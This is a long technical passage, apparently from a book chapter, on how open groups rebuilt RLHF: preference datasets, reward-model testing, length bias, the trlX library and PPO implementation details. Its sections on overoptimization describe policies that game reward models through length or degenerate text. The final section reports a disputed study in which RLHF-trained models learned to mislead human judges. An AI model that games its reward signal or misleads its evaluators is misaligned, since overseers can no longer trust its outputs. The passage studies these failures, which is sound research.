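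A ban could also affect academic projects, because the same technique produced Alpaca, and even Olmo's developers used text from other companies' models. Kratsios said that lawful distillation into smaller models has an important place in open research, and Amodei limited his proposal to industrial-scale distillation. Neither specified how many examples a university could collect. Some developers give permission in advance. DeepSeek's license for R1, for example, expressly allows others to train on the model's outputs.

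## Rebuilding the preference data and the reward model

Open groups found useful comparisons much harder to obtain than demonstrations, even though a comparison takes a labeler less time. The best-known LLaMA chatbots of early 2023 had no reward model.

### Why comparisons are hard to obtain

Developers can train any model on demonstrations, but comparisons are most useful for the model that generated the responses, because reward models are unreliable on text unlike their training data. Developers therefore want labelers to compare responses from the model being trained or a similar one, which researchers call on-policy data. To collect it, a group needs a decent supervised model, a service that shows the model's responses to labelers, and new comparisons whenever the model has changed much.

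Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes how companies buy comparisons. A small contract costs about $500,000 and brings weekly batches for six weeks. The buyer and the vendor refine the instructions during the first weeks, and the buyer usually has to discard more of this early data than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week the data should visibly improve the model. A team new to RLHF may not have a working pipeline by then, and it has to keep paying for judgments of a model it doesn't trust. Vendors favor large or famous customers, and some delivered what they had promised only after threats of legal or financial action. Their standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. Purchases of human-written demonstrations are less rushed because the demonstrations don't depend on the current model's responses.

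The quality of preference data also depends on how a developer trains and supervises its labelers. Stiennon's trained and supervised labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what made an answer helpful, and these workers agreed with its researchers only about 63 percent of the time.

Meta gathered more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 batches and kept them private. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

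### The open datasets

Outsiders therefore relied on a few public collections. The HelpSteer row describes HelpSteer2, the second version of Nvidia's dataset.

| Dataset | Source of prompts | Judges | Size | License | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization, 2020 | Reddit posts | Trained contractors | About 65,000 training comparisons | Unclear | One task, with responses from old models |
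| WebGPT, 2021 | Mostly a Reddit question forum | Contractors | 19,600 comparisons | Unclear | Reward models predict the choices poorly |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless, 2022 | Crowdworkers' conversations, some meant to provoke harmful answers | The same crowdworkers | About 170,000 comparisons | MIT | Low agreement with Anthropic's researchers |
| Stanford Human Preferences, 2023 | Posts in 18 Reddit communities | Reddit voters | About 385,000 comparisons | No standard license, since users own their text | Popularity stands in for quality, and people wrote every response |
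| OpenAssistant, 2023 | Volunteers | Volunteers | 10,968 complete conversation trees | Apache 2.0 | People wrote most responses, and most contributors were young men |
| UltraFeedback, 2023 | Public instruction datasets | GPT-4 | Over 60,000 prompts, four responses each | MIT | Some pairs have equal scores, and some prompts come from the TruthfulQA test |
| HelpSteer, 2024 | Mostly ShareGPT | Paid annotators | 10,681 prompts, two responses each | CC BY 4.0 | Small, with many vague prompts and similar responses |

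Stanford Human Preferences corrects for one bias in votes, which is that earlier comments have more time to collect them. The dataset includes a pair only if the comment with more votes was not posted first. But Reddit users wrote both comments in each pair, so training on them gives a reward model no examples of the typical mistakes of a language model.

### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant, the most ambitious open attempt to collect human feedback, began in January 2023. The Decoder names Andreas Köpf, Yannic Kilcher, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann as its founders. LAION, a German non-profit for open AI, hosted the project, and several companies donated computing power. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

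The volunteers built conversation trees. One person wrote a prompt, several others wrote competing replies as the assistant, and more people continued from those replies. Any path from the first prompt down the tree is a complete conversation. The website divided the work into small tasks, so a tree could keep growing after a volunteer left. Writing prompts was so popular that the ones to be continued were chosen by lottery, and 52,159 of the 66,497 trees never grew beyond the first message.

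Other volunteers ranked the replies to each message. To combine conflicting rankings, the team used a variant of Tideman's voting method. For every pair of replies, this method finds which one the majority prefers, then accepts these results in order from the widest margin to the narrowest. It skips any result that contradicts those already accepted, so it always produces a ranking, even when the majority preferences form a cycle (Condorcet's paradox).

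Volunteers earned points for their work and more points if others ranked their replies highly. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that listed the users with the most complaints against them. The volunteers were still not representative. In a survey with 270 responses, 89 percent of respondents identified as male and the median age was 26. A few very active users wrote much of the data.

The team trained reward models on the rankings and used those models for PPO. The table gives a few of the results. The first column of scores is the average over seven standard language tasks, the Elo rating comes from comparisons of chat answers, and the last column is the share of programming problems solved.

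| Model | Language tasks | Vicuna Elo | OpenAI Evals | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B, supervised | 68.0 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, RLHF | 68.5 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Falcon 40B, supervised on top-ranked conversations | 74.0 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| ChatGPT | | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

RLHF raised the Elo rating by 89 points, enough to win about 63 percent of comparisons with the supervised model, but it lowered the programming score. The Falcon model was rated higher than ChatGPT even though it solved an eighth as many programming problems, so the rating is weak evidence of ability.

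Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not get the uniform gains from RLHF that OpenAI had reported. They suspect the reward data was the cause. InstructGPT's labelers ranked responses from OpenAI's own models, while OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly ranked replies that other people had written, because the project already needed those rankings for quality control. The reward model therefore had to score model-written text, which made up little of its training data. The team planned to test this explanation by collecting rankings of its own models' responses.

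In October 2023 Kilcher announced the end of OpenAssistant. Willison reports in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the founders considered the project a success because other teams had trained on its data, but they could no longer justify the effort of running and moderating the website. The final dataset is called oasst2, according to the project page. OpenAssistant showed that volunteers will write and rank thousands of conversations, but collecting new judgments for every new policy requires a permanent organization.

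### The turn to AI feedback

A language model can judge new responses within hours. In AI feedback, a program gives a strong model a prompt, two responses and a set of criteria, and records which response the model chooses. Anthropic used this method in December 2022 to train a model to be harmless, with written principles as the criteria. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

UltraFeedback applied the idea to general instructions. For each prompt, it collected four responses from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 graded them for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers usually turn the grades into a comparison by pairing the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The dataset became popular after Hugging Face trained its chatbot Zephyr on it.

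Some developers construct preference pairs so that nobody has to judge which response is better. If the instruction is to write a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", a program can ask a model for one poem with that rule and one without it, then label the poem written with the rule as the better response to the full instruction. The Code-Preference-Pairs dataset pairs working code with a copy containing deliberately inserted bugs. For mathematics, developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

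AI feedback makes on-policy data affordable, but when a single model judges every pair, its biases run through the whole dataset.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated labelers

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI labels could replace human ones in research on training methods. The simulated labels were meant to help other researchers find the best method cheaply, not to train a good model. Researchers could then pay for human labels just once.

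AlpacaFarm fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples, had the model write pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and collected human and simulated choices between the responses in each pair. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people 65 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 66 percent of the time. Even so, experiments with GPT-4's labels gave misleading results, particularly about overoptimization. Its choices were too consistent, whereas human choices vary from person to person and from one occasion to the next.

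The team therefore created 13 simulated annotators, using different OpenAI models, prompt formats, example answers and numbers of pairs per request. It also reversed 25 percent of the choices at random. If an annotator would choose response A with probability $p$, the recorded choice is A with probability

$$0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p.$$

Even if every annotator prefers A, the random reversals leave only 75 percent of the labels in its favor. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a score gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, so the reward model cannot learn a larger gap from these labels, however obvious the choice is. The team left the reversals out of the final evaluation because they shrink every difference between models without changing their ranking.

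To validate the simulator, Dubois and colleagues trained models with each method twice, once on simulated choices and once on human choices. Simulated annotators judged the models trained on simulated choices, and people judged those trained on human choices. Across eleven models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Some of these were existing models that the team hadn't trained, so only the judging differed for them. Without them, the correlation was 0.94. The best training method was PPO, which raised the model's win rate against text-davinci-003 from 44 to 55 percent.

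Simulated labels cost $6 per thousand, compared with about $300 for human labels. The close match in rankings supports using the simulator to choose between methods, at least for small models and everyday instructions. It doesn't show that a model trained on AI feedback behaves like one trained on human feedback, because two groups of models can rank in the same order and still have different faults.

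### Testing a reward model

Reward models are usually tested on comparisons left out of training, by counting how often they give the higher score to the response a person chose. Disagreement between labelers limits this accuracy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on 73 percent of pairs. If each labeler independently makes the more common choice with probability $q$, then $q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73$, which gives $q = 0.84$. A perfect reward model, which always predicts the more common choice, would therefore match a single labeler 84 percent of the time. The limit is lower if some pairs are harder than others. InstructGPT's reward model reached 69.6 percent accuracy on labelers whose comparisons weren't in its training data.

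Reward models' results on different held-out sets are not comparable, so in March 2024 Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published RewardBench. It contains about 3,000 prompts covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response. The better response, such as a program without a bug, is often verifiably right, so disagreement between labelers matters less. Leading reward models soon scored above 90 percent.

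Saumya Malik and colleagues followed with RewardBench 2 in June 2025. It uses new prompts, mostly from real users, and in most of its categories the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. Scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. The format alone could explain much of the drop. If a model prefers the good response to any one bad response 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it prefers the good response to all three bad ones only $0.9^3$, or 73 percent, of the time.

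RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of best-of-n sampling well, which is unsurprising because best-of-n is the same task with more candidates. The scores were less useful for PPO. A poor reward model led to a poor policy, but beyond a moderate score, higher scores improved the policy little. A high-scoring reward model could also give bad results if it came from a different model family than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a leading reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

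Accuracy also doesn't measure the gaps between scores, which affect the policy. In the earlier example of the KL penalty, three responses had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the best policy at $\beta = 1$ gave the last one a probability of 0.37. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 would keep the same order but lower that probability to 0.12. A developer can correct for uniformly small gaps by lowering $\beta$, but that can't correct for a reward model that clearly separates the test responses but barely separates the policy's own responses. Noam Razin and colleagues proved in 2025 that policy training is very slow in that case, so a less accurate reward model can produce a better policy in the same time.

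### How much of the reward is length

A reward model can also pick the better answer for the wrong reason, such as its length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained LLaMA 7B with PPO on three public datasets: WebGPT's comparisons, Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes, and RLCD, whose worse answers came from a model asked to be unhelpful. PPO made the answers longer on all three, and on WebGPT the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

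To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers grouped the answers by length into 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after PPO within each range. If PPO had improved the answers in other ways, rewards would have risen within each range too.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
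| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the last row, the team discarded the reward model and rewarded only length, with

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\operatorname{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

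where $L$ is a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. An answer of exactly $L$ tokens earns 1, and one half as long earns 0.5. This formula, which contains no information about the question, reproduced three quarters of PPO's advantage over an even split on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets.

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators judged these comparisons, and their bias toward long answers may explain part of the result. It can't explain all of it, because picking the longest of eight supervised answers gave longer text than the length-only reward on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48 and 52 percent of the time. Removing the KL penalty also made the answers longer on those two datasets but reduced the win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps the policy from adding length in easy ways, such as repetition, so the policy has to write more descriptive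 answers.

The bias toward longer answers came mainly from the reward models. During training, their predictions stayed close to even on most pairs, and their few confident predictions, including many wrong ones, largely followed length. The researchers tried balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack Exchange, where the policy's answers became shorter than the supervised model's and judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57 percent of the time. But on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, close to chance, and on RLCD scores still followed length. Changes to PPO itself, such as a higher KL penalty, limited the growth in length but always lowered the reward.

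### An audit of the public preference data

Later datasets were much larger, but few people had examined them pair by pair. Hamish Ivison and colleagues compared whole datasets in 2024 and found that synthetic ones gave better results than human-annotated ones. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual pairs in five collections: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, Code-Preference-Pairs, a general mixture called ORPO, and TuluDPO, the 273,000 pairs that the Allen Institute assembled for Tülu 3.

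The audit had three steps:

1. The team trained the same models on each dataset with DPO, keeping the settings fixed, and averaged the results of 14 tests.
2. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled each prompt by task, difficulty and quality.
3. A separate reward model, FsfairX, scored both responses in each pair.

TuluDPO gave the best average results. It raised a supervised Llama model's average from 50.1 to 54.0, compared with 51.4 for UltraFeedback and 50.4 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 was also the smallest dataset, and the Llama judge rated 35 percent of its prompts as average or worse. In every dataset except the programming one, FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs.

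Djuhera and colleagues interpret the other 20 to 30 percent as pairs in the wrong order, but a reward model can't establish that. InstructGPT's reward model failed to predict new labelers' preferences about 30 percent of the time, and this wasn't taken to mean that the labelers were wrong. FsfairX also isn't fully independent, because its training data included UltraFeedback. For HelpSteer2, the auditors made the pairs by averaging human ratings of five qualities. Two of these were complexity and verbosity, so an answer could win because it was wordy.

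Training on the filtered data provides better evidence. The team kept pairs with clear prompts and a preference order that FsfairX confirmed, removed duplicates, and then added back examples of tasks that had become too rare. The resulting dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30 percent fewer than TuluDPO, which supplied 81 percent of them. UltraMix raised the Llama model's average to 56.0, and each of the eight models in the study had its best average with it. The largest gain over TuluDPO was on TruthfulQA, and UltraFeedback reuses some of that test's questions. Excluding TruthfulQA reduces UltraMix's lead on the Llama model from 2.1 to 1.7 points.

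No single filter was enough. On HelpSteer3, a newer version of Nvidia's dataset, the Llama model's average rose by 0.7 points when training used only the pairs that FsfairX ranked in the same order as the dataset, but fell by 1.1 points when it used only pairs with a large gap between the scores. The large-gap filter discards close comparisons, and Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the direction of a preference matters more for training than its apparent strength.

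## Rebuilding the reinforcement learning step

A group that had demonstrations and a reward model still had to make PPO work on a large language model. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, a coalition of open-source groups and companies announced that it would carry out the whole InstructGPT method in public.

### CarperAI's announcement

CarperAI, which led the coalition, described itself as the newest lab within EleutherAI. It promised to use RLHF to train a language model to follow instructions, and to release the model. EleutherAI and a startup called Multi would do the training. Scale AI and Humanloop, a company that adapts language models to human feedback, would help collect the human judgments, and Hugging Face would host the model.

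Habib gave the planned size as 70 billion parameters in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*. The coalition would train the model from scratch on a supercomputer belonging to Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. It would use a "Chinchilla-optimal" amount of text, which by the usual rule of thumb means about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for this model. TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* reported that Stability AI had raised $101 million that same week.

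CarperAI also opened a public list of research questions about InstructGPT, CarperAI's *BigModelName* (2022):

- How often do people prefer PPO to PPO-ptx, and why did OpenAI choose 27.8 as the weight of the pretraining gradients?
- How do the size and noisiness of the PPO gradients compare with those of the pretraining gradients?
- How important is supervised fine-tuning on human-written responses?

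The list received its last change on November 8, 2022, four weeks after CarperAI created it.

There seems to be no public record that the coalition either released or cancelled the 70-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *CarperAI* page gives a total of 14 models. The ten most recently updated include models for summarizing Reddit posts, models for editing code and a 13-billion-parameter chatbot, but no 70-billion-parameter instruction model. In a biographical note, Castricato (2023) listed leading the CarperAI team among his previous jobs.

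StableVicuna, a chatbot released in April 2023, was the closest CarperAI came to keeping its promise. Stability AI called it the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. Its developers fine-tuned Vicuna on OpenAssistant's conversations, Alpaca's examples and 437,605 prompts with responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then trained a reward model on about 517,000 public preference comparisons, two thirds of them derived from Reddit votes, and used it to train the chatbot with PPO.

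StableVicuna went through all three of InstructGPT's steps, but much of its supervised data was imitation data and its base model was Meta's. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry, the developers did not publish its training code. They did publish trlX, the general library they used for the reward model and PPO, and it became CarperAI's main contribution to open RLHF.

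### Four networks in memory

*Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes the usual setup, in which PPO trains a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model and a value network that starts as a copy of the reward model. The reference and reward models stay frozen.

A parameter stored in 16 bits takes 2 bytes. Training it with Adam, the usual optimizer, takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of its gradients. Frozen networks need only their parameters, as *HybridFlow* (2024) points out. With 7 billion parameters in each network, the memory adds up as follows:

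| Network | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 16 | 112 GB |
| Value network (trained) | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reference model (frozen) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | 252 GB |

Most of these projects used data-center GPUs with 80 GB of memory. PPO on 7-billion-parameter models needs at least four of these GPUs, while supervised fine-tuning of one such model needs two. These counts exclude the memory for activations, the intermediate results kept to compute gradients, which can add a great deal more.

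Saving memory may have been another reason for OpenAI to use a 6-billion-parameter reward model and value network with its 175-billion-parameter policy. At these rates the four networks take about 3,260 GB, compared with 6,300 GB if all four had 175 billion parameters.

The networks also have to wait for one another. *ReaL* (2024) counts six operations in each round of training. The policy generates responses; the reward model, the reference model and the value network each process them; then the policy and the value network train. A developer can run all the networks in turn on the same GPUs, or put them on separate GPUs so that some can run at the same time. Separate GPUs are often idle, though. In one arrangement that *HybridFlow* analyzes, the GPUs holding the policy and the value network were idle for a third of the time.

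### Why writing the responses takes so long

A network can read a finished response in one pass, but it needs a separate pass for every token it writes. In each pass the GPU has to fetch all the parameters from its memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model that means moving 14 GB, which takes about 7 milliseconds on a GPU that moves 2,000 GB per second. A 500-token response therefore takes at least 3.5 seconds, however fast the GPU can calculate.

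Generating many responses together is more efficient because the GPU can apply the parameters it fetches to all of them. But the responses end at different times, so toward the end of a batch the GPU may be working on only a few long ones. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68 percent of RLHF time. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it takes 70 percent of computing resources for reasoning models that write up to 16,000 tokens. For a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, generating the responses for a single round typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

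### TRL, RL4LMs and trlX

Three open libraries let researchers run this process without writing all the code themselves. Leandro von Werra began TRL in 2019 by reimplementing Ziegler's work on GPT-2 to make its text more positive. TRL later became a general library at Hugging Face and added multi-GPU training. RL4LMs, released by Rajkumar Ramamurthy and colleagues in 2022, offered several reinforcement learning algorithms and many tasks and metrics for medium-sized models. CarperAI designed trlX for large models. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) describe support for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

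One of the two main ways Havrilla and colleagues reduced memory use was to let networks share layers. The policy's lower layers stay frozen and so match the reference model's, which lets the policy, the reference model and the value network share a single copy. The team tested this on models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, training them to produce positive text. They could freeze about half of the layers without lowering the highest reward the model reached. On the larger models, freezing layers saved nearly half of the memory.

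The other way is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the whole network and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. If $W$ is a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. The full matrix has 16.8 million entries. With $r = 1$, the correction has 8,192. Switching the correction off gives back the original network, so the policy and the reference model can share one set of parameters, and the reward model and the value network can share another. In principle, that cuts the 252 GB to about 28 GB plus the small corrections.

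At 6.9 billion parameters, LoRA trained 0.03 percent of the parameters and cut memory use to a third. The memory saving was smaller than calculated, probably because activations still take up memory. A correction with $r = 1$ was enough to reach the highest reward, but writing positive text is an easy task, and such a small correction might not be enough to teach a model to follow varied instructions. With LoRA and frozen layers together, a medium-sized model fits on one consumer GPU.

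For bigger models, trlX divides the work among GPUs, which can hold different layers or different parts of the same matrix. When Havrilla and colleagues wrote their paper, no other library they compared combined these methods. To speed up generation, trlX lets developers use larger batches for writing responses than for training on them, but generation could still take up to ten times as long as a training pass.

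### What trlX showed about the earlier steps

Havrilla and colleagues used the library to repeat Stiennon's work on summarizing Reddit posts and Anthropic's work on helpful dialogue. Human annotators compared each PPO model with a supervised model of the same size. They preferred the PPO model's summaries more than 70 percent of the time at 6 and 20 billion parameters, and its dialogue at least 60 percent of the time at every size from 160 million to 20 billion.

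The dialogue experiments are also relevant to CarperAI's question about human-written responses. The team tried PPO directly on base models, without supervised fine-tuning. Only the models with 6 and 20 billion parameters learned to raise the reward, so demonstrations matter most for weaker models. The base models that learned kept more of their other abilities, as the percentages below show for a 20-billion-parameter model. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and in TriviaQA, it answers factual questions.

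| Test | Base model | Supervised | Supervised, then PPO | PPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 53.5 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 54.8 |
| LAMBADA | 72.0 | 50.5 | 52.9 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA | 25.9 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 22.7 |

Havrilla and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT's results fit that conclusion less well, because several of its test scores fell much further after PPO. The supervised step in trlX may also have been unusually harmful. It used a learning rate ten times that of PPO, and the drop on TriviaQA from 26 percent to 4 percent is very large for a model trained on ordinary dialogue. The reported human comparisons leave out the PPO-only models, so they don't show whether people would have liked those models' answers.

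The library also includes ILQL, which learns from a fixed set of responses labeled +1 or −1, without a reward model or new responses. Annotators preferred ILQL's responses to the supervised models' nearly as often as they preferred PPO's, and ILQL took much less computation to train than PPO.

### Reproducing the summarization results

Because Havrilla and colleagues compared each PPO model only with a supervised model of its own size, their results don't show how quality grows with model size. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce Stiennon's findings on that relationship in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, and they call their work the first open reproduction of those findings.

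The replication team chose summarization over instruction following because bad summaries are easy to recognize. They usually leave out something important or make something up, while checking an instruction-tuned model's output may mean reading 800 lines of code. Summaries are also short, so each experiment took less time and the team could find mistakes sooner. OpenAI had also published its summarization data, some of its code and a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model, but outsiders have none of these for InstructGPT.

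Huang and colleagues used 116,722 Reddit posts with human summaries for the supervised step and as prompts for PPO. They trained the reward model on the 92,858 comparisons in OpenAI's released training file, which is more than Stiennon's paper reports. The base models were three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI. Stiennon's team had searched for the best learning rate at each step, but Huang and colleagues used a single rate, $3 \times 10^{-6}$, for every step and size. They ran everything with four random seeds. PPO training used a million responses, about eight and a half per post.

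GPT-3.5 compared the models' summaries with the human ones:

| Pythia model | Reward model's accuracy on human comparisons | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | Result of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | About 40% | Two of the four runs failed |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% | Better than OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% | Best run preferred to human summaries nearly 80% of the time |

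The trend matches Stiennon's. Larger supervised models had higher ROUGE scores, larger reward models predicted people's choices better, and larger PPO models won more often. This is good evidence that the method works outside OpenAI, with another base model and newly written code.

The evidence for the exact win rates is weaker, because GPT-3.5 judged the summaries instead of people. PPO made the summaries longer, and GPT-3.5, like some other model judges, favors longer text. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared summaries of similar length, and PPO still beat supervised fine-tuning at every length. But PPO's win rate rose with length, either because the longer summaries were better or because of GPT-3.5's bias toward length.

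The failed runs clearly overoptimized the reward model. Their policies moved about 50 and 85 nats from their starting points, much further than Stiennon's final models. They ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 percent of the time. The runs still succeeded on the objective that PPO maximizes. With $\beta = 0.05$, a divergence of 85 nats subtracts 4.25 points of reward, and the reward model overrated the text by enough to offset that penalty. A team that had tried only one seed might have missed the problem, or concluded that PPO doesn't work on small models.

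### Details that can ruin a run

Huang and colleagues list 25 details of the data, models and training. OpenAI's paper leaves out many of them, so the team read OpenAI's code, examined the output of its released model and sometimes had to guess. They tested only one detail, reward whitening, by running PPO with and without it. For the others, they rely on how PPO works and on what they saw while building the system.

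Responses in a batch must have the same length, so programs add padding to the shorter ones. Many programs use the end-of-text token as padding and exclude padding from training. The model then never learns to produce the end-of-text token, and it keeps writing after the summary is complete. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their models learned to stop.

The reward model also depends on the end-of-text token. It produces a score at every position, but training uses only the score at that token, and the others are meaningless. In one example, the score was −1.83 at the last word of a summary, 0.24 at the question mark after it and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. Reading the score two positions too early would therefore give an acceptable summary a strongly negative score.

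A response without an end-of-text token has no valid score. The team sampled exactly 53 tokens for every summary, deleted everything after the first end-of-text token, and gave a fixed reward of −1 to summaries without one. They inferred that OpenAI had done something similar, because its model's summaries always ended properly and within the limit.

Normalization matters because the reward for leaving out the end-of-text token is fixed at −1. Adding a constant to every reward normally has no effect on the best policy, but here the −1 does not shift with the other rewards. If ordinary summaries scored about −4, leaving out the token would gain 3 points, and PPO would train the model never to stop. Like Stiennon's team, Huang and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. A summary well below that average can still score less than −1, and one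 from their supervised model received −3.4.

Another detail is turning off dropout, a common technique that disables random parts of a network during training. PPO compares each token's new probability with the one recorded when the text was generated, and before the first update the two should be identical. With dropout, the same network gives a different probability every time. If a token's probability is 0.10 during generation and 0.13 when training begins, the ratio is already 1.3, which is outside PPO's clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. If that token has a positive advantage, PPO would then ignore it, even though the policy hasn't been updated yet.

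Starting the value network as a copy of the reward model also matters, because the reward model has already learned to tell good summaries from bad ones. A value network with random parameters gives meaningless predictions at first, so the first advantages are mostly noise, and the policy may drift away from its good starting point before the predictions improve.

The prompt ends with "TL;DR:", which cues the model to write a summary. If the post is long, keeping only the first 512 tokens would cut off this cue. OpenAI's code instead removes the last paragraph of the post and leaves the cue in place.

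Stiennon's paper draws the initial weights of the reward model's last layer from $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the width of the network. Huang and colleagues call this a typo, because the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. The two agree if the paper gives the variance and the code gives the standard deviation. But a programmer who uses the paper's number as the standard deviation will start with weights about 64 times too small when $d$ is 4,096.

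### Keeping PPO stable

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) studied how PPO fails. The team, from Fudan University and ByteDance, trained a Chinese version of LLaMA 7B to be helpful and harmless. With ordinary PPO, the reward rose and the training loss stabilized, but people and GPT-4 did not rate the responses as better. The team calls this form of overoptimization "pattern collapse".

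When training went wrong, the reward and the loss did not show it, but three other measurements changed noticeably. The KL divergence from the reference model rose, the responses grew longer, and the policy's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's next-token predictions are, so it is low when a policy has settled on one pattern. All three measurements take little computation during training, so a developer can stop a bad run without paying people to judge it.

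The team then tried changes to PPO one at a time. One was to normalize and clip the rewards:

$$\tilde r = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose the average is 2, the standard deviation 1.5 and $\delta$ 0.3. A suspiciously high reward of 8 becomes 4 after normalization and 0.3 after clipping. A reward of 2.5 also becomes 0.3. The policy then gains nothing from pushing one response to an extreme score.

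Clipping made training steadier, but even with a $\delta$ of 0.3 the warning measurements kept rising slowly, which suggests that training would have collapsed later. Only a penalty on the KL divergence, or a term for the policy's entropy (how varied its choices are), kept training stable for long. The researchers combined the techniques that worked into a version they call PPO-max and released its code and their reward models.

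The result on the KL penalty can be reconciled with Gao's finding that the penalty does no more than stopping early would. Havrilla and colleagues, who used a weak penalty, had to stop early to avoid overoptimization. A penalty lets a developer train for longer without picking the right moment to stop.

The three projects disagree about another common measure, which is to divide the rewards by their standard deviation:

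| Project | Task | Effect of dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues | Summaries and dialogue | Better results |
| Zheng and colleagues | Chinese dialogue | Same failures as without it |
| Huang and colleagues | Summaries | Shorter summaries that won less often, but equally good at equal length |

Rescaling the reward can also change the effect of the KL penalty, which may be part of the explanation. If a program divides the reward model's score by 2 and then subtracts the usual KL penalty, the penalty counts for twice as much relative to the score. That helps only if the penalty was too weak to begin with. A setting from one project can therefore fail in another that has a different reward model or applies its steps in a different order.

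Zheng and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy doesn't show whether it is ready for PPO. Theirs was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave poor results with the 200-step version.

### A disputed result about misleading humans

Mistakes in an RLHF system can also produce false conclusions about RLHF itself. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, reported that RLHF made models better at convincing human judges without making them better at their tasks. One task was programming. In the other, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues stressed that nobody had set out to produce misleading models and that the behavior came from ordinary training practices.

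A group of researchers who wanted to extend this work reran the story task with the published code. At first they got the same result, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time. Even the supervised model that came with the code answered B 88.5 percent of the time.

They found a likely cause in the code. During PPO, the program cut every story to 482 tokens, although the model, Llama 2, could process 4,096. According to a check with GPT-4o, most of the shortened stories no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. The policy usually lacked the information to determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so the policy could earn more reward only by sounding convincing.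 In the programming task, the code cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions.

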